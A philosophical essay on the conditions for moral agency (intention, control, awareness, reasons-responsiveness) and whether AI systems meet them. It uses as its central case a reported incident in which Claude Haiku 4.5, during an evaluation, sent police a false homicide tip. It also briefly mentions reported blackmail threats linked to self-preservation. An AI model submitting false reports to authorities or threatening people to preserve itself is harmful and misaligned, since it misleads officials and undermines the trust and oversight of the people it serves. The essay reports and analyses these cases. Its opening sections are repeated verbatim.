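# Philosophical conditions for moral agency and whether artificial systems can meet them

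## What a moral agent is

A moral agent is an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers generally exclude very young children and other animals, and they disagree about machines. Proposed conditions for a machine to qualify include beliefs and intentions, control over its conduct, awareness of what it is doing, and an understanding of why it matters. Some writers add consciousness, autonomy, or the right kind of history.

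### One act, four questions

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages concerned an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and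 never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

The model caused whatever harm there was, since without its output there would have been no tip. But causing harm is not enough to be to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but he may well not be to blame for it.

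*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes the standard theory of action, on which an event is an intentional action if certain mental states, usually taken to be beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. Philosophers call these states intentional because they are about something, such as a belief about Switzerland or a desire for a marker pen. Whether Claude has such states bears on whether it acted or something merely happened inside it. It also affects how we should describe the case. A liar believes that what he is saying is false, so if Claude has no beliefs, the false statement the police received was not a lie.

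Moral responsibility here means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an action. It differs from legal liability, which can fall on a company whose staff did nothing blameworthy, and from duty, as when people say that rich countries have a responsibility to help poor ones. In their complaint, the Philadelphia police said that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They asked nothing of Claude. I suspect most people would react the same way, but a common reaction is only a starting point for an argument about whether the model was responsible.

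## What a moral agent is

A moral agent is an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers generally exclude very young children and other animals, and they disagree about machines. The conditions they have proposed for machines include having beliefs and intentions, control over their conduct, awareness of what they are doing and an understanding of why it matters. Some add consciousness, autonomy or the right kind of history.

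### One act, four questions

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. The page did not describe a perpetrator. Anthropic's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating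 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases it covers as minimal.

The model caused whatever harm there was, since without its output there would have been no tip. But causing harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but he may well not be to blame for it.

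The standard theory of action distinguishes a model's actions from things that merely happen inside it. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes the theory as holding that an event is an intentional action if certain mental states, usually beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. Philosophers call these intentional states, meaning that they are about something, such as a belief about Switzerland or a desire for a marker pen. Whether Claude has any affects even how we describe the case. A liar believes that what he is saying is false, so if Claude has no beliefs, it did not lie to the police, even though the sentence they received was false.

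To be morally responsible for an action is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for it. This differs from legal liability, which can fall on a company whose staff did nothing blameworthy. It also differs from responsibility in the sense of a duty, such as a rich country's responsibility to help poor ones. The Philadelphia police addressed their complaint to technology companies, which in their view must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, and asked nothing of Claude. Their response is evidence of whom people blame, but it doesn't show that people are right to blame them.

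A moral agent is an individual whom others can properly hold responsible and who can have duties (Cholbi 2015). A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses "patient" more loosely, for any person, group or thing that an action affects.) Anthropic responded to the incidents by changing how it trains Claude, and whether Claude had any interest in the matter is a question about moral patients. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, and an agent that nobody can wrong is at least conceivable. Evidence about whether a machine can suffer would therefore not by itself settle whether it is responsible.

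### Competing uses of the term

Philosophers have used "moral agency" to mean different things. Semler compares three philosophers. Vinit Haksar defines moral agents as "those expected to meet the demands of morality", and adds that they are accountable, have duties and are open to praise and blame. For Gary Watson, moral agents are those who can act effectively and competently in moral matters, and he also calls them autonomous and answerable to others. Nomy Arpaly writes about moral worth, meaning how much praise or blame a person deserves for a particular action. She never defines moral agency, so readers have to infer from her account of moral worth which capacities a moral agent would need.

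A system can handle moral matters competently without being an appropriate target of resentment. A program that allots donor kidneys by a fair rule might do so every day, and it would still be odd to resent it for a bad allocation. Small children are a different case. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral agents* (1998), Haksar points out that we tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may even punish it if that does some good, without thinking that it deserves to suffer. He separates a weak sense of moral agency from a Kantian one. The weak sense can include children, and also bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, on which we make moral demands. The Kantian sense requires an inner life and an enduring self, and it is the basis for thinking that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer for what he did.

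Haksar is also right that disagreement about whether robots are moral agents partly reflects these different standards. Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still give opposite answers, because one is asking whether it behaves well and the other whether it deserves blame.

Semler defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. Most critics of machine agency have this demanding sense in mind, though some writers on AI, such as Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, set weaker criteria that don't require a mind. Acting from moral reasons is an important part of Semler's definition. If an automatic filter caught the Philadelphia tip, it helped the investigators and a grieving family, but it didn't do so because a false lead would hurt them. A person who deleted the tip for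 that reason would have acted from a moral reason.

### Control, awareness and intention

Aristotle, in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, held that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, and that force or ignorance makes an act involuntary. Modern philosophers have turned these two excuses into two requirements for responsibility. The control condition requires an agent to have the right kind of power over what it does. The epistemic condition requires it to know, or be able to know, what it is doing and why that matters morally.

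The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the epistemic condition with the case of John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he doesn't seem blameworthy, unless his ignorance was his own fault. To be blameworthy, he might have to be aware of four things: what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives open to him. Philosophers dispute how much of this awareness is necessary. Most don't require knowledge in the strict sense, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes that the literature tends to speak of awareness, or true belief. For example, a poisoner who buys arsenic from a notoriously dishonest chemist has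 poor grounds for believing that it is arsenic, but he is no less guilty if the poison works.

Philosophers usually hold that responsibility requires both control and awareness, and that having both is enough. But the second claim is about persons, who are assumed to have beliefs and intentions. Whether a machine has them is one of the main things in dispute, so some authors list intentionality as a separate condition. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) makes it one of three requirements for free will, which many philosophers regard as a precondition of responsibility. The three are intentional agency (acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires), alternative courses of action to choose from, and causal control, meaning that the agent's intentional states make the difference to what it does.

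It is harder to argue for machine moral agency than against it, because a critic needs only one necessary condition that machines fail, while a defender has to show that they meet a full set of sufficient conditions. There is no agreed list of these conditions.

Having a capacity is also different from exercising it. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase is a moral agent because he has the general powers that responsibility requires, but we don't blame him because he isn't using them. A toddler who breaks one on purpose has acted, but on Semler's account is not a moral agent, because toddlers lack moral concepts. A single incident is therefore weak evidence about whether a machine is a moral agent. The false tip doesn't show that Claude lacks moral understanding, just as a thoughtless prank doesn't show that a teenager lacks it, and a run of impeccable behaviour wouldn't show that Claude has it.

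### Determinism

People often say that a computer cannot be responsible because it only does what its program and its inputs make it do. This objection reflects an old worry about human beings. Causal determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together make every event inevitable, including human decisions. Incompatibilists think that if this is true, nobody is free in the way that responsibility requires, because we have no say over the distant past or the laws, and so no say over what follows from them. Compatibilists think that free will and responsibility can exist even in a determined world. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a traditional version of their case, which distinguishes causation from compulsion. Chains stop a man from doing as he chooses, but a man whose choice has causes still chooses and does what he chose.

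Compatibilism is the majority view among professional philosophers. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2009 and 2020. According to PhilPeople, 59.1% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism in 2009 and 62.8% did in 2020, counting comparable departments. In 2020, about 13% favoured libertarianism, the view that we have free will and that determinism is therefore false, and about 10% said there is no free will.

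A philosopher in that majority can't rule out a machine as a moral agent just because its program determines its output, and has to say what else the machine lacks. Adding randomness to the program wouldn't help, because it would make the machine harder to predict without giving it more control. List therefore advises against looking for indeterministic algorithms or unpredictable behaviour when deciding whether an AI system has free will.

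### Consciousness and function

"Conscious" has two meanings. A being is phenomenally conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, memory, report and the guidance of action, whether or not the being feels anything. Philosophers illustrate the difference with an imagined "zombie", a creature that functions exactly as a human being does but feels nothing. In Semler's example, the zombie touches a hot stove, screams and pulls back its hand, but feels no pain. Semler considers access consciousness clearly necessary for moral agency. The main dispute is whether phenomenal consciousness is also necessary.

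Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system rather than by what the system is made of. On a functionalist account, to believe that it is raining is to be in a state that rain on the window tends to produce and that, combined with a wish to stay dry, leads to fetching an umbrella. This account doesn't require neurons, so a silicon system could in principle have beliefs. One can be a functionalist about belief without being one about pain, and many people find it much easier to accept that a machine might believe something than that it might feel pain.

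### Programmed and trained systems

Much of the older writing on this topic assumed hand-programmed machines, which follow rules that people wrote. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of industrial robots that follow a completely defined script, with little sensory input and no learning. If one of these robots does something surprising, an engineer can in principle find the line of code that explains it.

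A language model such as Claude is made differently. Its makers train a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, to predict text by adjusting the numbers a little at a time. Then they train it further to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. They choose the data and the training targets but don't write the resulting behaviour, and as Müller says of machine learning generally, the programmer doesn't really know which patterns the system has picked up. For example, nobody at Anthropic wrote a rule about inventing witnesses to murders. When Claude made blackmail threats in an earlier episode, the company had to investigate why. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company came to believe the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

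Trained systems do more than follow a programmer's instructions, but they don't necessarily govern themselves. Engineers call a system autonomous when it can perceive, learn and act without an operator. In moral philosophy, autonomy usually means something closer to choosing one's own goals and being able to reflect on one's values. A system can be highly autonomous in the engineering sense without having any autonomy in the philosophical sense.

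### The missing capacity

Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* describes the form that arguments against machine agency tend to take. The critic picks a capacity, claims that moral responsibility requires it, and argues that robots lack it. One candidate is understanding, and John Searle uses his Chinese Room argument to deny that running a program amounts to understanding anything. Daniel Dennett requires higher-order intentional states, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs. Raffaele Rodogno requires moral feelings. Robert Sparrow requires the capacity to suffer, because without it punishment makes no sense. Engineers reply to each of these arguments that they can build the missing capacity into the next generation of robots.

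Hakli and Mäkelä think the critic's strategy is generally good, but the reply has force, because what robots lack today doesn't show what they must always lack. Still, the reply is only a promise about future machines. Anyone who makes it concedes that present machines may fall short, and some of the promised capacities would be hard to recognise even if a machine had them. In 2016, Hakli and Mäkelä wondered whether a robot could ever think that it used to work in a factory, got bored and took up mathematics. A language model will now produce that sentence on request, but this doesn't show that anything was ever bored.

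Engineers can build whatever function a critic specifies and test that it works, but such tests can't establish phenomenal consciousness. A philosophical zombie, which behaves like a conscious being but has no experience, would pass them too. If responsibility requires felt experience, better performance can't show that a system meets this requirement.

Another condition concerns the agent's past. Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that robots could have every capacity critics require, including consciousness and emotions. They still doubt that such robots would be responsible, because other people would have engineered their values. Adding capacities to the next model can't remove that doubt, since it will have designers too. Defenders of artificial moral agency have to argue instead that an agent can be responsible even if others engineered its values.

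## Whether artificial systems have beliefs, desires and intentions

### The causal theory of action

On the standard theory of action, a movement is an action if the right mental states cause it in the right way, as when someone raises an arm. If someone's arm just goes up, for example because they were tickled in their sleep, the movement lacks that kind of cause.

Donald Davidson gave the best-known account of how beliefs and desires explain actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates it with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief the primary reason for an action, and held that it also causes the action. Suppose Larry also wants a cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. He then has a second good reason to go, but it isn't why he went. Davidson thought only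 causation could explain the difference between the two reasons.

Most causal theorists now hold that action requires an intention as well as a belief and a desire. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone can want clean teeth, and know that a dentist would clean them, without ever going. An intention settles whether to go and then controls what the person does.

The words "in the right way" exclude cases like Davidson's climber. He wants to shed the weight of the man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. A common solution is to require that the mental states keep guiding the movement while it happens. A climber letting go on purpose would adjust his hands if the rope stuck to them, whereas the nervous climber wouldn't.

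### Cancelling a booking

Suppose a woman tells an AI agent that she can't make dinner on Friday and asks it to cancel her table. The agent finds the confirmation email, opens the restaurant's website, enters the reference number and presses "cancel".

The belief would be whatever internal state carries the information that the booking is for Friday and that this button cancels it. The desire would be whatever state favours cancelling the booking. Philosophers call any such state a pro-attitude, and it need not involve longing or any other feeling about the dinner. The intention is harder to identify. It would be a state that commits the agent to using the website and keeps it at the task, so that it tries again after an error message and stops once the confirmation arrives. A plan that the agent writes at the start could be this state, but only if it guides the later steps.

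Something like the nervous climber's case can happen in a machine. The woman's request might crash the agent's software, and the crash might send the restaurant a garbled message that happens to trigger a cancellation. The same states would have led to the same result, but the agent wouldn't have cancelled anything intentionally. So a log showing a request and then a cancellation doesn't establish that the agent acted.

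Davidson also noticed that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man who flips a switch to turn on the light may also alert a burglar without meaning to. If the cancellation costs the woman her deposit, the agent has lost her the money, but perhaps not intentionally. In moral cases, people often care about the description that includes the harm.

### Three accounts of belief

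Whether the booking agent has beliefs depends partly on what a belief is. Representationalists think a belief is an internal state that stands for how things are and that the system relies on. They would look inside the agent for a state that stands for "Friday", change it to "Saturday", and see whether the agent then looked for a Saturday booking.

Interpretationists don't require a system to have any particular internal component in order to have beliefs and desires. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The evidence that a system has them is then the success of those predictions. On Daniel Dennett's version, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable"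 in this way is by definition an intentional system. List expects many people to find this too generous, since it seems to make agency depend on the observer.

Functionalists identify a belief by what it does, so they would check how it changes in response to new information. If an email moves a dinner from Friday to Saturday, the agent should also conclude that Friday is free, and shouldn't change its belief about the restaurant's address. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) applied tests of this kind to early language models, checking whether changing one belief also changed the beliefs it entailed and left unrelated ones the same.

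The accounts can imply different conclusions about the same machine. An enormous lookup table that stores an answer to every possible question might be as predictable as a person. A strict interpretationist would have to credit it with beliefs, but most functionalists and representationalists would not.

### Does predicting text require beliefs?

Some critics think the way language models work rules out beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues called the models "stochastic parrots", which stitch words together without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only represents which words are likely to come next, so its workings can't be sensitive to truth. It may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but people who say Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi is don't mean it literally.

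In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply that denying language models beliefs because they only predict the next word confuses a goal with the means to it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still has beliefs about companies because she needs them to make money. Similarly, tracking what is true might help a system predict the next word, though they don't claim that it must. In some environments accurate beliefs bring little advantage, and in others forming beliefs at all isn't worthwhile. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

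I think this is right but incomplete. The incentive is mixed, because people write many falsehoods and a model that predicts text well has to predict those too.

Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments show how hard it is to test empirically whether a model has beliefs. They used probes, small programs that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activity. One probe sorted scientific statements into true and false with 83% accuracy. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and some other negations to the training data raised it to only 53%. The probe had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training examples, rather than what the model took to be true.

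Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) had more success looking for a map in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They fed nearly 40,000 place names to Meta's Llama-2 models and trained simple probes to recover each place's latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the locations of places it hadn't seen. For sites within New York City, the figure was only 36%.

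Gurnee and Tegmark warned that a probe may extract information that the model does not use. If a model represented only which country a town is in, the probe could learn the geography and put every town in the middle of its country. They therefore left whole countries out of the probes' training data. The probes then got the relative positions of the missing places roughly right, but not their absolute positions, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as weak evidence that the map was in the model rather than the probe. They also found individual neurons that tracked place and time, and intervened on them to check that the model used them. This last step matters most to a representationalist, who would not count a map as a belief unless the system used it.

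### Evidence from newer models

Larger models seem to be more coherent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, found that their answers passed checks for consistent belief more often than those of smaller models.

Smolin and Wilder's September 2026 study is a much more direct test of the interpretationist account. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others requiring a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, z, between 0 and 1, from some of the answers and treated it as the model's degree of belief. Then they used z to predict the answers they had held back.

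For yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are constants that they estimated for each question. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief can only make "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction the exercise would be worthless, since a flexible enough formula could squeeze any behaviour at all out of one number.

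For the most capable models, the predictions ordered answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate in an area that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. This counts against the view, which Goldstein and Levinstein also reject, that memorised answers and shallow shortcuts explain everything the models do.

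Smolin and Wilder also worded the same choice in different ways. They told a model to act if the probability was above one third, told it that a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm, or told it that it could bet at two to one. An agent that only maximises expected payoff should make the same decision in each case. Smaller models often answered differently depending on the wording, but the strongest models mostly did not.

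An interpretationist should conclude that the best models have beliefs, at least about kidneys and werewolves. A functionalist also has good evidence, since something common to all the answers seems to influence different decisions, but the study didn't look for it inside the models. The evidence from inside models is weaker. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to believe one thing and say another. The detectors that read the models' internal activity did far worse on them than on models that were only prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed.

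It is also unclear whether a belief would belong to the model or to a single run of it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning preceded them. So if Claude did lie to the Philadelphia police, the liar may have been one run of the model, and other runs may have believed something else.

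None of this is much evidence about desires or intentions. Smolin and Wilder supplied the payoffs in many of their questions, so a model that chose according to those payoffs showed at most that it aims to do as it is told. Each decision also took only one step, while an intention has to last. An agent gives better evidence of an intention when it meets an error, tries another route and stops once it has succeeded.

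### Searle's Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough for intentionality, however well the program performs. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols, copies out the symbols specified by the rules, and passes them back. He seems fluent to the people outside, but he doesn't understand any Chinese, even though he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program.

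Searle accepted that machines can think, since he took the brain to be a machine that does. But he held that an artificial mind would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, and that a program alone can't do this.

The usual functionalist reply is that the man is only part of the system. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, and if anything in the room understands it, the whole system of man, rules and notes does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Functionalists can say that there would then be two systems in one head, and that the man's ignorance doesn't settle what the other one understands. Our intuitions against this are weak evidence, because a man who had memorised such a good program would be very unlike anyone we know.

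Functionalists and Searle disagree about which causal powers a mind requires. Functionalists think the relevant powers are neurons' effects on one another and on the body, and that a machine could reproduce these effects. Searle thought a program that reproduced them would only simulate a mind. Tests of a model's behaviour cannot settle this disagreement, because both views are compatible with the same behaviour.

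### Johnson on designers and users

In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) starts from the causal theory and lists five conditions for an action: an agent with mental states, including an "intending to act"; an outward bodily event; a causal link from the mental states to the event; an effect in the world; and someone whom the effect can help or harm. She grants that computers can meet the last four, since a program's internal state can cause it to turn off a life-support machine.

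Johnson holds that computers lack mental states, most importantly the intending to act. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun at hand, but only John shoots her. Only John formed an intending to act, and Johnson traces this difference to the two men's freedom.

She does grant computers a kind of intentionality, because they are directed at things in the world and poised to respond to them, but she holds that designers put it there and users activate it. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Nobody meant to kill that child, but the intentions of the designers and soldiers explain why there was a mine in the field. She says the same of a program that teaches itself to break into computers in ways its designer can't foresee. It learns the way its programmers made it learn, so it always acts together with its designer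 and user.

A functionalist can accept all this history and still deny that it determines what the program's states are now. The landmine is also a poor model for the booking agent, because a mine does one thing in response to any sufficient weight. Suppose the woman misremembers her booking as Thursday's, but the agent reads the email and cancels Friday's. The agent's designers had never heard of her dinner, and she had the day wrong, so neither she nor they supplied the information that guided the cancellation. Johnson could reply that the email has meaning only because people use words in certain ways, but that is equally true when a human secretary reads it.

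Her argument about intending has another problem. She considers the suggestion that some computers might be free because they aren't deterministic, and replies that we have "no way of knowing" whether this is like human freedom in the way that matters. This uncertainty is a reason to suspend judgement, but she concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own.

### Keshet on commitments

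Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, updates the argument for language models. He distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, where a state means something to the system that has it, from derived intentionality, where outsiders supply the meaning. When a woman thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning rather than mistaken.

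He argues that a morally responsible agent must be able to take on commitments, which requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own. Someone who makes a promise can later see that she has kept or broken it, and can answer for it. Language models, he says, have neither capacity. They learn statistical patterns among words, and a model may produce the claim that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without reconciling the two.

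Keshet considers the functionalist objection and replies that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about what happens between inputs and outputs, which is why they can deny that the lookup table has beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann's point about the investor also counts against his appeal to statistical learning, because we can know what training rewards without knowing what the system had to develop to earn the reward.

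The inconsistency about promises is a better objection, and people can test it. Arguing both sides of a question isn't enough to show a lack of commitment, since barristers do it as part of their job. A better test is how a system treats its own promises. Suppose the booking agent promises to cancel by five o'clock, misses the deadline, notices, tells the woman and tries to get her deposit back. A functionalist would count that as at least the beginning of a commitment. If the agent drops the promise as soon as the conversation moves on, Keshet's case looks stronger.

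Even an agent that passed every such test wouldn't satisfy Keshet if its states still meant nothing "for the system itself". If that phrase means that the system uses the states to find its way around and correct its own errors, researchers can test for it. If it means that there must be a subject to whom the states are present, no further fact about how the system works will settle the matter. Keshet says that a thermometer doesn't "experience or understand" temperature, which suggests that he means the second. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. That disagreement would be about what a belief is, or about consciousness, and more test cases wouldn't resolve it.

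### Agents that are not moral agents

If the functionalists are right and the booking agent has beliefs, a desire and an intention, then it is an agent, though not necessarily a moral one. Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* counts dogs as agents because they do things, but not trees, because growing leaves isn't an act. On his account, a moral agent must also be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

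Suppose the woman asks the agent to clear her Friday, and one of the bookings is a taxi to take her elderly neighbour to dialysis. The agent finds the booking, cancels it and checks that the cancellation went through. Its beliefs about the taxi are accurate and its plan works. But if it cannot recognise a sick man's missed treatment as a reason not to cancel, then although it has acted efficiently, blaming it makes no more sense than blaming a cat for stalking a bird.

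## Control as responsiveness to reasons

The agent that cancelled the neighbour's taxi may have been unable to recognise a missed dialysis session as a reason to stop, or it may have recognised the reason and carried on, as a callous person might. It looks like a candidate for blame only in the second case. But someone could excuse it in both cases by saying that, given its program and the woman's request, it couldn't have done anything else.

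The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) lists "I had no choice" and "It was unavoidable" among the things people say to escape blame. These excuses seem to rest on the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. Most philosophers once took this principle for granted.

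### Frankfurt's counterexample

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that this principle is false, beginning with a case of coercion. Suppose Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, we excuse him. But if he takes the threat seriously and still acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thought he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though he would have given in to the threat if he had decided differently.

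A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, and waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will use a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him perform the action. Jones decides on the action by himself, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but everything happened just as it would have without Black, so Black's presence seems a poor reason to excuse Jones.

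Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a twitch of the face. According to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, some philosophers reply that Jones could have given a different sign and so had an alternative, which they call a "flicker of freedom". This alternative seems too small to matter, because it is hard to see how the possibility of a different twitch could make Jones responsible for murdering someone.

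If Frankfurt is right, a machine's lack of alternatives doesn't by itself excuse it either, and its responsibility depends on the process that led to its action.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of responsibility on this idea. They call access to alternatives regulative control. Jones lacks it because of Black, but he still has guidance control. An agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer's *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* ties responsibility for actions to guidance control, which can exist in a deterministic world.

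The mechanism is the process that actually produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To find out whether it responds to reasons, we imagine the same kind of mechanism operating in other situations, where the reasons are different. We ignore the situations in which Black steps in, because his potion would replace Jones's deliberation with something else. Jones's deliberation may therefore be responsive to reasons even though, with Black in the room, it could have only one outcome. (The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which is a further problem for a system that other people designed.)

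Responsiveness consists of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza argue that responsibility requires much more receptivity than reactivity.

### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Let K be the kind of mechanism that produced the action, and let a sufficient reason be one strong enough to justify doing something else. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three standards:

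- K is strongly responsive if, were K operating and were there a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise the reason, choose accordingly and do otherwise. Here we look at the situations most similar to the actual one.
- K is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which K operates, there is a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises it and does otherwise because of it.
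- K is moderately responsive if, when K operates, the agent recognises reasons in a pattern that an outsider who knew the agent's values and beliefs could understand. Some of these reasons must be moral. In at least one possible situation, the agent must also react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

The strong standard would excuse too many people. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) describes Thomas, who has promised to collect you from the airport. He knows he ought to go but stays at home to watch a favourite film. He ignored a sufficient reason to go, so he fails the strong standard, but he is plainly to blame.

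The weak standard is too lenient. Coates and Swenson adapt an example about Eric, who treats a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but not a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000. He can pass the weak standard because there is a possible situation in which the price stops him, but he doesn't understand what is wrong with paying $1,000. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require a pattern in the reasons an agent recognizes. They also require the agent to recognize some moral reasons, so a machine that tracked prices and deadlines perfectly but never registered harm to anyone would fail.

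Their demand for reactivity is still very low. Coates and Swenson also describe Marcia, who knows she should go to the airport but fails to because she is depressed. She would leave her flat if it caught fire or if someone offered her a million dollars, and that is enough to meet the moderate standard. *Revising Reasons Reactivity (2014)* reports Alfred Mele's objection that such weak reactivity is inadequate, and Michael McKenna has suggested requiring the agent to react in more than one scenario. Coates and Swenson leave the threshold open, but they hold that Marcia is responsible, though less so than Thomas, because it would take a much bigger change in her situation to get her to leave.

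### Ten refund requests

Suppose an online shop's AI agent refuses to refund an $80 heater because the customer missed the 30-day deadline. We then give it ten variants of the request, each with a sufficient reason to grant the refund. In one, the customer was in hospital. In another, the shop's own email gave the wrong deadline, and in a third, the heater has started to smoke. If the ten variants are equally similar to the original case, the strong standard requires the agent to grant the refund in all ten.

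System A recognises the reason in nine variants but pays in only three. System B recognises the reason in four variants that follow no pattern, and pays in all four. For example, it treats a hospital stay of six days as a reason to pay, but not a stay of five or seven days.

| | Recognises | Pays | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
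| System B | 4 of 10, no pattern | 4 of 10 | No | Yes | No |

A meets the moderate standard as long as the nine reasons it recognises form an understandable pattern and some of them are moral. B treats customers slightly better, but only A has the kind of control that Fischer and Ravizza require. A is like a clerk who knows that customers deserve refunds but usually refuses them. That clerk is easier to blame than one who gives refunds for no intelligible reason.

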